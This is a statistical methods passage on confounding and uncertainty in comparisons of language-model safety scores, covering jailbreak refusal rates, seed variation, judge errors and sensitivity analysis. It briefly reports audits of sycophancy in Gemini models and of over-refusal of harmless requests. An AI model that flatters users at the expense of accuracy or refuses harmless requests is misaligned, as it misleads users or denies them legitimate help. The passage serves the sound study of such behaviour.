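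Greater precision can't fully explain why the robot study found a date effect and the Moral Machine study did not. The release dates of the robot study's models span at most 27 months, so their standard deviation can't be much more than 13 or 14 months. The study's date effect is therefore at least three-quarters of a residual standard deviation per year. The largest improvement within the Moral Machine study's 95% interval is about 0.37 of a residual standard deviation per year.

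Capability could explain some of the date effect in the robot study. Nakao and Takemoto cite research in which models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model performs like one released a year earlier with about eleven times as many parameters, so among models of equal size, the newer ones are also much more capable. The same problem arises when comparing models of equal price, if newer models offer more capability for the same money.

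But capability gains of that kind don't seem to bring models closer to human moral preferences. If an elevenfold increase in effective size had the same effect as an elevenfold increase in parameters, the distance from those preferences would fall by about 20% per year at a fixed size. The largest fall within the Moral Machine study's interval is 8%. Either capability per parameter grew more slowly among these models, or agreement with people depends on something about size that better training doesn't reproduce.

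The type of behavior each outcome measures may matter more. Refusing harmful commands is a standard aim of safety tuning, whereas Takemoto chose the Moral Machine partly because developers are less likely to have trained for it. If developers improved their safety tuning over time, violation rates would fall while the other two outcomes stayed much the same. The overlap between date and family in the robot study could produce the same pattern without any improvement in safety tuning.

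A re-analysis could separate these explanations by using the same models for both outcomes. Takemoto's results are public, and Nakao and Takemoto have released their commands and evaluation code. Both studies include Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. An analyst could:

1. Select the open-weight models that both studies tested, with extended reasoning switched off.
2. Regress the violation rate on size and date, with a fixed intercept for each family.
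3. Replace size with a capability score and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat both regressions for distance from human preferences and for the over-refusal rate.

| Date effect on the violation rate | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Disappears with family intercepts | The sample mixes older Llama models with newer models from other families |
| Remains with family intercepts but disappears with the capability score | Newer models are more capable at the same size |
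| Remains in both regressions, while over-refusal rises with date | Newer models are stricter |
| Remains in both regressions, with no rise in over-refusal and no date effect on moral preferences | Developers got better at training models to refuse harmful commands |

Qwen and Gemma would supply most of the evidence, because the Llama models all build on versions released within a few months of each other. If adding family intercepts made the date effect disappear, the analyst would need to check the effect's confidence interval. An interval that still included a fall of 13 points per standard deviation would mean the sample had too few generations per family to settle the question.

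## Comparing models that share a base model or a training recipe

Two models built from the same base model share their pretraining data, data cut-off and pretraining developer, so none of these can explain a difference in their safety scores. Using family intercepts requires assuming that such influences are equal within a family, whereas a shared base model guarantees it. This approach also leaves safety training free to differ, unlike giving every model equal practice before a test.

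If pretraining and post-training contribute separately to a safety score, then:

safety score = base model's contribution + post-training's contribution + chance

When two models share a base model, subtracting one's score from the other's removes the base model's contribution. The remaining difference comes from post-training and from chance, which includes anything the developer doesn't deliberately choose, such as the order of the training examples.

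| Comparison | Held constant | What the difference in scores estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its finished version | Pretraining | The effect of all post-training, including refusal policy and ordinary instruction training |
| Two finished models from one base model, with different safety data | Pretraining and the rest of post-training | The effect of replacing one safety dataset with the other |
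| Repeated runs of one recipe | Every choice the developer made | Chance |
| One model with and without its safety measures | Pretraining and, ideally, capability | The combined effect of safety training and filters |

### What a shared base model leaves open

A model's safety score can change during post-training because the model has become more or less likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones. Ai2, a research institute, has released its OLMo 2 1B model at several stages of post-training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested three of these versions for reference in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model answered 14.7% of plainly harmful requests and 55.7% of harmless ones. After further training on preferences and by reinforcement learning, it answered 22.8% of the harmful requests and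 70.0% of the harmless ones.

The later stages mostly made the model less strict, which looks like a loss of safety if only harmful requests are considered. Its discrimination, calculated from both refusal rates as for models P, Q and R, barely changed (1.19 before and 1.27 after).

To isolate the effect of safety data, researchers have to match everything else, including the amount of data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on refusals the models generate themselves. An existing method, SafePath, adds a short fixed safety reminder to the model's reasoning and normally uses far fewer examples, so its weaker results could be due to the smaller dataset. But when the researchers gave SafePath the same prompts as ThinkSafe, its average rate of harmful answers was still 11.5%, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap.

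Two models should count as sharing a base model only if their final pretrained weights are identical. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued the pretraining of a partly trained Pythia-1B model separately on web text and on safety-related text. The extra 500 million tokens were about 1% of what the model had already seen. Both versions then received identical post-training. During preference training, the web version's refusal rate fell by 18.2 points and the safety version's by 10.5.

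This result also shows that the effect of post-training depends on the base model, because the same post-training had different effects on two nearly identical models. An estimate from one base model may therefore not hold for another.

### How differently identical recipes turn out

Chang and colleagues measured the role of chance by repeating whole training runs. They used 25 pretraining datasets, which they call data recipes, and three publicly released 1-billion-parameter models trained on each. The three models differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then made two post-trained versions of each model using Tülu 3, Ai2's open recipe, with the examples in a different order for each version, giving 150 models in total.

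Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Another model, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the non-refusal rates across prompts, which shows whether the models fail on the same prompts. Two models would still have a correlation of 1 if one refused 10 percentage points less often than the other on every prompt.

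Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, and this noise lowers the correlations. Chang and colleagues corrected for it using each model's reliability, which they estimated by comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered answers:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

For a typical pair from different runs of one data recipe, the correction raises the correlation from 0.77 to 0.81. The averages are:

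- 0.984 for two models post-trained from the same base model
- 0.811 for two models whose base models come from different runs on the same data
- 0.779 for two models whose base models trained on different data

A new pretraining run changes which prompts a model fails on much more than a new dataset does, and reusing the same seed hardly reduces this effect. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844, because tiny differences in the hardware's calculations add up during training.

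The judge doesn't seem to have created this pattern. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand without knowing which model had written them, and models from the same base still agreed more than models from different runs.

Shared base models matter when testing whether two developers' models refuse different things. If a developer's models all come from one or two base models, their unusually bad results on an item may reflect chance in one training run rather than the developer's policy.

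### Changing only the safety data

Chang and colleagues compared the influence of a training run with that of safety data. They took the three base models from one data recipe and replaced the safety examples used in fine-tuning, which made up 110,800 of the 866,138 examples in the original mixture. The replacements came from other public datasets and contained the same number of refusals of harmful requests. The preference training and all other settings stayed the same.

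| What the two models share | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Base model only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

All the models in this table share the same pretraining data. Across all prompts, the correlation between models with the same base model but different safety data is 0.256 lower than between models with the same safety data but different base models (95% interval 0.235 to 0.278). Which prompts the models failed therefore depended more on the safety data than on the base model's training run.

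Chang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that models from one base would correlate above 0.811 even with different safety data. The result of 0.558 clearly contradicts it. The difference of −0.256 comes from the same analysis, but they did not preregister a test of it.

This result comes from the WildJailbreak prompts, where changing the safety data has a far larger effect than changing the run. On HarmBench, its effect is slightly smaller than that of changing the run. Tülu 3's safety data includes nearly 50,000 WildJailbreak training examples, and replacing that data removed them. Much of the safety data's effect here therefore probably comes from training on the test task. WildJailbreak also supplies 2,000 of the 3,212 prompts, so a different mix could have reversed the overall result.

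The choice of safety data also changed how often the models failed to refuse. According to the judge, the rate was 49% with Tülu 3's data and 25% with the replacement, although Chang and colleagues had expected the replacement to do worse. On two other data recipes, the rate fell by 16 and 14 percentage points.

The true size of the fall is uncertain because WildGuard often misclassifies refusals as answers. In a manual check across all 25 data recipes, only 53% of the responses it marked as non-refusals were actually non-refusals, compared with 76% for models trained on the replacement data. Multiplying each non-refusal rate by the matching share cuts the gap from 24 points to about 7. For the Tülu 3 models from this data recipe, the share was 75%. Using that instead of 53% would give a gap of about 18 points, but the 75% is based on only ten responses.

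### How much of a residual can be chance

Chang and colleagues also split the variation in overall non-refusal rates by source. The standard deviation is 3.5 points between data recipes, 2.7 points between runs on the same data and 2.1 points between post-training runs on the same base model. The last two combine to about 3.4 points, so a single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by about that much.

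If these errors are roughly normal, two models with identical recipes would differ by up to 9.5 points in 95% of cases. For two models from the same base, the limit is about 5.8 points because they share the random variation from one pretraining run. All these figures use WildGuard's labels, and differences in the true rates may be around half as large.

An analyst who measured safety-tuning effort, policy, data vintage and contamination perfectly would still find differences of this kind between models' safety scores, and no control variable could remove them. In Chang and colleagues' data, comparing two data recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Even when the averages were at least 2 points apart, the order was wrong 14.8% of the time.

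Testing more models helps most if they come from separate pretraining runs. The average for four models post-trained from one base model has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for two models from separate runs. Many fine-tuned versions of one base model therefore provide less evidence about a developer's methods than the same number of separately pretrained models would.

Random variation of this size can't explain the largest gaps between developers. Nova-Pro and Mistral-Large differ by 50 points in residual AgentHarm score, although that is a different test of much larger models. But chance alone could explain a 5-point gap between two developers when each is represented by a single model.

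There is less evidence on larger models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) repeated three recipes for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, using two random seeds for each. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in refusals of harmless requests. Harmless requests also gave noisier results in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where one model's standard error was 4.5 points. Measuring strictness with harmless requests may therefore require more models than testing with harmful requests.

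### When the test changes the answer

Matching the base model does not fix a bad measurement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on harmless datasets and compared each with its original version. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions from four sets and used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to classify whether the answers were harmful.

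| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After training on mathematics (GSM8K) | After training on multiple-choice science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

After training on ARC, where the correct answers are single letters, the Qwen models replied with single letters to almost anything, including the safety questions. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, which inflated the large increases in the models' unsafe response rates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

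The same mistake can make a safety technique look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety training, cut Qwen-3-4B's harmful answers after fine-tuning on ARC from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. It also made the replies more coherent, so not all of the 44-point improvement counts as added safety.

Other conclusions depended on the choice of benchmark. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. The choice of judge also mattered. Llama Guard detects harmful content, while SORRY-Bench's judge detects compliance, and a model can comply with a dangerous request without giving harmful details. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the data while its compliance rose.

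A safety test run only in English could show no difference between two safety datasets that have very different effects in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of translated versions.

The choice of when to stop training can also decide the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and less common later. They recommend choosing training settings by performance on the intended task, which prevents researchers from picking whichever version suits their argument. They also recommend measuring perplexity, or how surprising the replies are to another language model, because high values can indicate incoherent text. Chang and colleagues instead removed incoherent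 answers with an automatic check, and including those answers made almost no difference to their results.

### Results with and without safety measures

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model from its base, but its developer can test it before and after adding safety measures. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) proposes that companies publish both sets of results. It defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial tasks. Many developers train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may never produce such a model during development and would have to build a "helpful-only" version for testing.

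For a pure refusal benchmark, calculating the improvement from safety measures would add little to a residual comparison. A model that refuses nothing scores zero, so the improvement equals the released model's score.

The proposal would be more useful for benchmarks such as AgentHarm, where scores depend on both refusal and ability. If a helpful-only version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60 on AgentHarm, then 0.60 of the released model's 0.89 would reflect inability and only 0.29 would reflect safety measures. Capability tests on the helpful-only version would also give a score that refusals couldn't lower, though other post-training would still affect it.

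In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published both kinds of result:

- OpenAI reported both for its o1 model.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities but did not say how often they refused, and it published no matching results for the released models.
- Google reported only post-mitigation tests of dangerous capabilities for Gemini 1.5.

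These companies' documents for later models may contain more information. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers called for a comparison of risk with and without safety measures, but Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop that provision.

Labels such as "low-refusal" make results hard to compare. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some tests of Llama 3.1 as running "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests. Using such a model as the baseline would make safety measures look less effective than they are.

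In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o and o1 as outsiders, without access to pre-mitigation versions. They estimated the models' dangerous knowledge using WMDP's chemistry questions, which are harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be attacker might make. Both models answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Their similar scores on the original questions rule out ignorance as the reason for o1's lower compliance, but don't show which part of o1's training was responsible, because the two models may differ in much more than their safety measures.

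### What matched comparisons cost

Repeating a pretraining run takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues report that other researchers needed about 15,000 hours on A100 chips for each of ten models with 7 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues instead used existing runs of models with at most 1 billion parameters. The experiment with replacement safety data used only three base models for its main comparison, so its confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about the prompts much better than uncertainty about the base models.

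The results may not carry over to frontier models. The extra agreement between models from the same base was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Those sizes are too small and too close together to predict the effect in frontier models. Chang and colleagues also stopped before the reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2's recipe. More work on post-training might make models vary less between runs, or it might add new sources of variation.

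Matched comparisons also can't directly show which of two companies does better safety work. That would require applying both companies' post-training to the same base model, which outsiders can't do without the data and training code. Even then, the answer could depend on the base model, as it did for the two versions of Pythia-1B. A company could at least repeat its post-training several times from one base model, without any new pretraining, and publish the spread in safety scores. Outsiders could then use that spread as a minimum estimate of the chance variation in the company's results.

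## Testing how much confounding could remain

Analysts who can compare only released models can still work out how much independent evidence those models provide and how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn a result.

### Counting developers as well as models

A regression on 24 models contains less evidence than it seems to if models from the same developer tend to fall on the same side of the line. The design effect measures the loss:

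design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per developer and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the residuals' variance that lies between developers. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective number of independent models. With four models from each of six developers and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the effective number is 24 / 2.5 = 9.6. Standard errors should then be about 1.6 times as large as they would be for 24 independent models.

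Adding more models from the same six developers helps little. At a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of models can't exceed 6 / 0.5 = 12, however many each developer releases. Two models from each of twelve developers, again 24 in total, give an effective number of 16.

Wang and colleagues' corrected figures for developer differences, 34% for misalignment safety and 57% for jailbreak safety, give a rough idea of ρ. At those values, 24 models, four from each of six developers, would provide about as much information as 12 independent models for misalignment safety and 9 for jailbreak safety.

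The effective number of models is lower still when groups differ in size. In that case, m is the group size averaged over models rather than over groups, so large groups count more. If one developer supplies 12 of the 24 models and six others supply two each, m is 7 and the effective number falls to 6, even though there are now seven developers.

These figures apply to an average score. For the slope of capability in a regression without developer intercepts, the analyst multiplies ρ by the intraclass correlation of capability. If that correlation is 0.6, the design effect in the first example falls from 2.5 to 1.9.

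The same formula applies to repeated prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. A judge model scored 8,830 responses to 350 prompts on a scale from 1 (least sycophantic) to 5 (most sycophantic). Responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses carry as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. Keough warns that the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

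That correction is probably too harsh for comparisons between Gemini generations. All eight versions answered the same prompts, so prompt difficulty largely cancels out when the analyst subtracts one generation's score from another's. When Keough compared the generations prompt by prompt, the differences remained highly significant.

The small number of models is a bigger limitation. Without added safety instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5 (95% interval for the increase, 0.64 to 0.85). This interval reflects how precisely the audit measured two Gemini 2.0 models and three Gemini 2.5 models, not how much another model trained the same way might differ.

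Keough also concludes that capability gains don't make models more resistant to sycophancy. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the score on GPQA's hardest subset rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, while average sycophancy barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42. But this is one pair of models from one developer, and Google may have changed its safety training between them. Even thousands more responses from these two models wouldn't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

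Repeated answers from the same model can add very little independent evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers provided about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Different models also tended to err on the same questions, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. ρ for developers may therefore be quite low on some tasks, and analysts should estimate it from their own residuals.

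### Clustered standard errors and their limits

An ordinary standard error treats every model's residual as a separate draw. A clustered standard error allows any pattern of dependence among a developer's models and assumes only that developers are independent of each other. For the slope in a regression on capability alone, the analyst does the following:

1. Multiply each model's residual by the difference between its capability and the average.
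2. Add up these products within each developer.
3. Square the developers' totals, add them together and take the square root.
4. Divide by the sum of the squared capability differences.

When a developer's products have the same sign, they add up to a larger total, which raises the clustered standard error. But with few developers, that standard error can be far too small. For the nine invented models, the totals are 4.5 for A, −9 for B and 4.5 for C. The clustered standard error is 0.18, or 0.24 with the usual small-sample correction, compared with 0.57 from the ordinary formula. This makes the fitted slope of +2.5 look even more certain, although the true slope is −2.

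Part of the problem is that the regression picks the line that makes the clusters' residual totals add up to zero, so these totals tend to understate the true errors. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. It also reports that when each model is a cluster, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8–12% on panels of 11 to 20 models. Wang and colleagues' largest sample has 12 developers, and the HELM Safety comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic has only two.

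A wild cluster bootstrap usually works better with few developers. It simulates data in which capability has no effect but each developer's residuals stay together:

1. Fit the regression with the capability slope fixed at zero, and save the predictions and residuals.
2. Flip a coin for each developer. On tails, reverse the sign of all its residuals.
3. Add the residuals back to the predictions to create artificial safety scores.
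4. Fit the full regression to these scores and record the t-statistic, using clustered standard errors.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large, ignoring sign, as the real one.

The number of developers limits how small the p-value can be. Six developers allow 64 patterns of coin flips. Two of them, all heads and all tails, always reproduce the size of the real t-statistic, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or 0.03. With five developers the minimum is 0.06, so the result can never be significant at the 5% level. With only the three developers A, B and C, the minimum is 0.25. Multipliers with more than two possible values allow more patterns, but the data still come from the same developers. The test can also be unreliable for a trait that only one or two developers have, such as open weights in a sample of mostly closed models. *Cluster-Robust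 Inference* (2022) is a practical guide to these methods.

When a comparison includes very few developers, it may be best not to generalise to other models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating such results as descriptions of the models tested. An analyst can still generalise to new prompts if the prompts are independent draws from a defined population.

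### The robustness value

Clustering and bootstraps deal with chance, but they do nothing about an omitted factor. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the omitted-variable formula in terms of two shares:

- p is the share of the remaining variance in capability that the omitted factor explains, after the regression's other predictors.
- q is the share of the remaining variance in safety that it explains, after those predictors and capability.

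The size of the bias is then:

bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom) × √(q × p / (1 − p))

In the nine invented models, effort explains 90% of the variance in capability and all the variance in safety that capability leaves unexplained. The fitted slope has an ordinary standard error of 0.567 with 7 degrees of freedom. The bias is therefore 0.567 × √7 × √(0.9/0.1) = 4.5, which is the difference between the fitted slope of +2.5 and the true slope of −2.

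When nobody has measured the factor, p and q are unknown. The robustness value, RV, is the value that both would need to have for the bias to equal the whole estimate:

f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

RV = (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) / 2

Suppose an analyst regresses safety on capability and release date for 25 models, and the capability slope has a t-statistic of 3. With 22 degrees of freedom, Cohen's partial f is 0.64 and the robustness value (RV) is 0.47. An omitted factor could bring the estimate to zero if it explained 47% of the remaining variance in both capability and safety, but not if it explained less than 47% of both. A factor that explained all the remaining variance in safety would need to explain only 29% of the remaining variance in capability.

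A weaker factor could make the result lose significance. Cinelli and Hazlett's version of RV for the 5% level is 0.17 here. This version is especially important in small samples, where the ordinary RV can be high even for a weak result. With 22 degrees of freedom, a t-statistic of 2 is not significant at the 5% level, yet its RV is 0.35. By comparison, a study of violence and attitudes to peace in Darfur has a t-statistic of 4.18 but an RV of only 0.139, because it has 783 degrees of freedom. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett use that study to demonstrate their software in *sensemakr*.

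Calculating f requires the ordinary standard error, even if the analyst reports a clustered one. The simple formula for the significance version also assumes ordinary standard errors, so an analyst who uses a cluster bootstrap has to compute that version numerically.

The data should have one row per model. If each row is a single response, capability is the same for all of a model's responses, and a confounder that also varies only between models can't explain why those responses differ. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that the usual RV is then too low. The correction divides f by the square root of the share of residual variance between groups. In a study of how rising sea levels affect support for climate policy, only 32% of the residual variance was between counties, so the correction raised the RV from 7.4% to 12.7%.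 The same correction applies to a trait that all of a developer's models share, such as open weights.

The robustness value is little use for a gap between only two developers, because any company-wide trait that differs between them, such as refusal policy, matches the developer variable exactly. In that case p equals 1, and the formula sets no limit on the bias.

### When is a robustness value high enough?

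Safety-tuning effort is strong enough to reverse the slope in the nine invented models, even though their RV of 0.78 seems reassuringly high. How reassuring an RV is depends on how strong the omitted factors are likely to be. Analysts often judge this by comparing the omitted factors with one they have measured, such as release date.

Suppose that in the regression on 25 models, date explains 30% of the variance in capability and 10% of the variance in safety that capability leaves. Putting these shares straight into the bias formula suggests that an equally strong omitted factor would cut the slope by 32%. Cinelli and colleagues advise against this shortcut because leaving out the factor distorts the observed shares too. For an omitted factor that is exactly as strong as date but unrelated to it, their method gives:

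a = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, and b = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11

p = a = 0.43

q is at most b × (1 + a) / (1 − a) = 0.28

Such a factor could cut the slope by as much as 71% and reduce its t-statistic to about 0.7, so the slope would keep its sign but no longer be statistically significant.

Cinelli and colleagues also simulate a case in which the true effect is zero and the omitted factor is exactly as strong as the measured one. The regression without the omitted factor estimates an effect of 0.50. Adjusting for that factor with the shortcut reduces the estimate to 0.31, while the proper method correctly reduces it to zero.

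An analyst can compare the strength of a possible unmeasured confounder with that of all the developer terms together. In the Darfur study, a confounder a tenth as strong as the 485 village terms could cut the estimate from 0.097 to 0.02, and one a fifth as strong could reverse its sign. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when there are few models. If 25 models came from six developers, the five developer terms would explain about 22% of the remaining variance in capability by chance alone. If the regression already has developer intercepts, the remaining threat is something that changes within developers, such as safety tuning that increases with each release, and fixed differences between developers are a poor guide to its strength.

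*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) also notes that there may be no good reason to expect unmeasured factors to resemble measured ones. A poor proxy for effort can make a fragile result look solid. In the earlier example, the index of safety effort swapped the scores of developers B and C. An omitted factor as strong as that index could remove at most 11% of the capability slope, but adjusting for true effort reverses the slope.

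The comparison with date assumes that the omitted factor is unrelated to date, which is doubtful for safety-tuning effort because it probably rises over time. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) develops an alternative for omitted factors that correlate with the measured ones. For predictors that are constant within a developer, Strezhnev recommends adding developer averages of variables such as date before using them for comparison.

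According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), one of the hardest parts of sensitivity analysis is judging whether a problematic factor is plausible. Cinelli and colleagues warn against treating the robustness value as a test to pass. Someone defending a result should explain why no factor is likely to be strong enough to overturn it, and a critic should name one that could be. The robustness value also doesn't account for noise in the capability score, which can shrink a slope even when no factor has been omitted.

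### Checks that need little new data

Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a result depends on a single company. In Wang and colleagues' data, the average within-developer correlation between capability and misalignment safety is −0.14 across six developers, weighted by each developer's number of models (eight for OpenAI, four or five for the others). The average would be −0.41 without OpenAI and +0.01 without Qwen. For jailbreak safety, the average is +0.26, and it would range from +0.12 when OpenAI is left out to +0.36 when Google, Meta or Mistral is left out. The positive sign for jailbreak safety is therefore more stable than the negative sign for misalignment safety, though neither average is precise.

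Removing one developer at a time can't detect confounding that all the developers share. In the invented data, removing A, B or C gives slopes of +1.9, +2.7 and +1.9, all with the wrong sign. The changes in slope can still be used to estimate uncertainty with a standard method called the jackknife, which gives a standard error of 0.75, about four times the clustered one. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) covers such methods.

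To test whether a developer's residual depends on its specialities, an analyst can rebuild the capability score without mathematics, then without coding, and so on, and record how far each developer's average residual moves. If one developer's residual moves by several points when the mathematics tests are dropped, its apparent safety advantage may reflect the skills it emphasised in training. Where base-model scores are available, using them instead also tests whether post-training has distorted the capability measure.

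An analyst can also compare only models released within, say, six months of each other. This reduces differences in safety methods and in the age of the training data, but not differences between developers. Suppose A, B and C each release their least capable model at the same time. A line through those three models has a slope of +3, even further from the true −2 than the line through all nine. A narrower window also leaves fewer models and usually a smaller range of capability, so the analyst should check the confidence interval before concluding that an effect has disappeared.

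A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect. For the credit question, this could be a translation test that is not part of the capability score. The analyst computes residuals on it in the same way as for safety. Suppose one developer leads another by 0.6 standard deviations in residual safety and by 0.5 in residual translation. Safety tuning is then a less convincing explanation for the safety lead, because the capability score may understate the general ability of that developer's models. A translation gap near zero would make such an understatement less likely.

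Negative controls can't detect every problem. A translation test can't reveal a leaked safety benchmark or a strict refusal policy. It also can't show whether safety tuning has biased the slope of capability, because tuning should not affect translation. Using several controls is safer than relying on one, since a model might refuse some items or have been trained for a particular test.

### What to report and what to look for

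The report should also include the scoring method. In the Gemini audit, the main judge was also one of the eight models tested. When Keough had four judge models score 1,200 of the responses, about half of the noise in the scores came from differences between judges, which repeated votes from one judge would not reduce.

| What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The question (ranking, scaling or credit) and the adjustments it needs | The analysis adjusts for safety-tuning effort, then ranks developers on their safety work |
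| The number of responses, models, developers and base models, and the largest developer's share | The sample size counts only responses or prompts |
| How much capability varies within developers | Developer intercepts, but most developers have one model |
| The capability benchmarks, and whether post-training could have changed the scores | One benchmark, or a set that favours one developer's speciality |
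| Raw scores and slopes with and without each adjustment | Only residuals appear, or a second regression explains them without including capability |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | A safety lead with no results on harmless requests |
| Release dates, data cut-offs and any checks for contamination | A trend over time presented as better safety training |
| Intervals that account for dependence within developers | Narrow intervals based on resampled responses, or a claim of significance with five or fewer developers |
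| Both robustness values, and the factors most likely to exceed them | The word "robust" without a named factor |
| Results without each developer, with other capability scores and in narrower release windows | The sign depends on one company or one benchmark |
| The judge model, its error rate and results from a second judge | The judge is one of the tested models, with no outside check |
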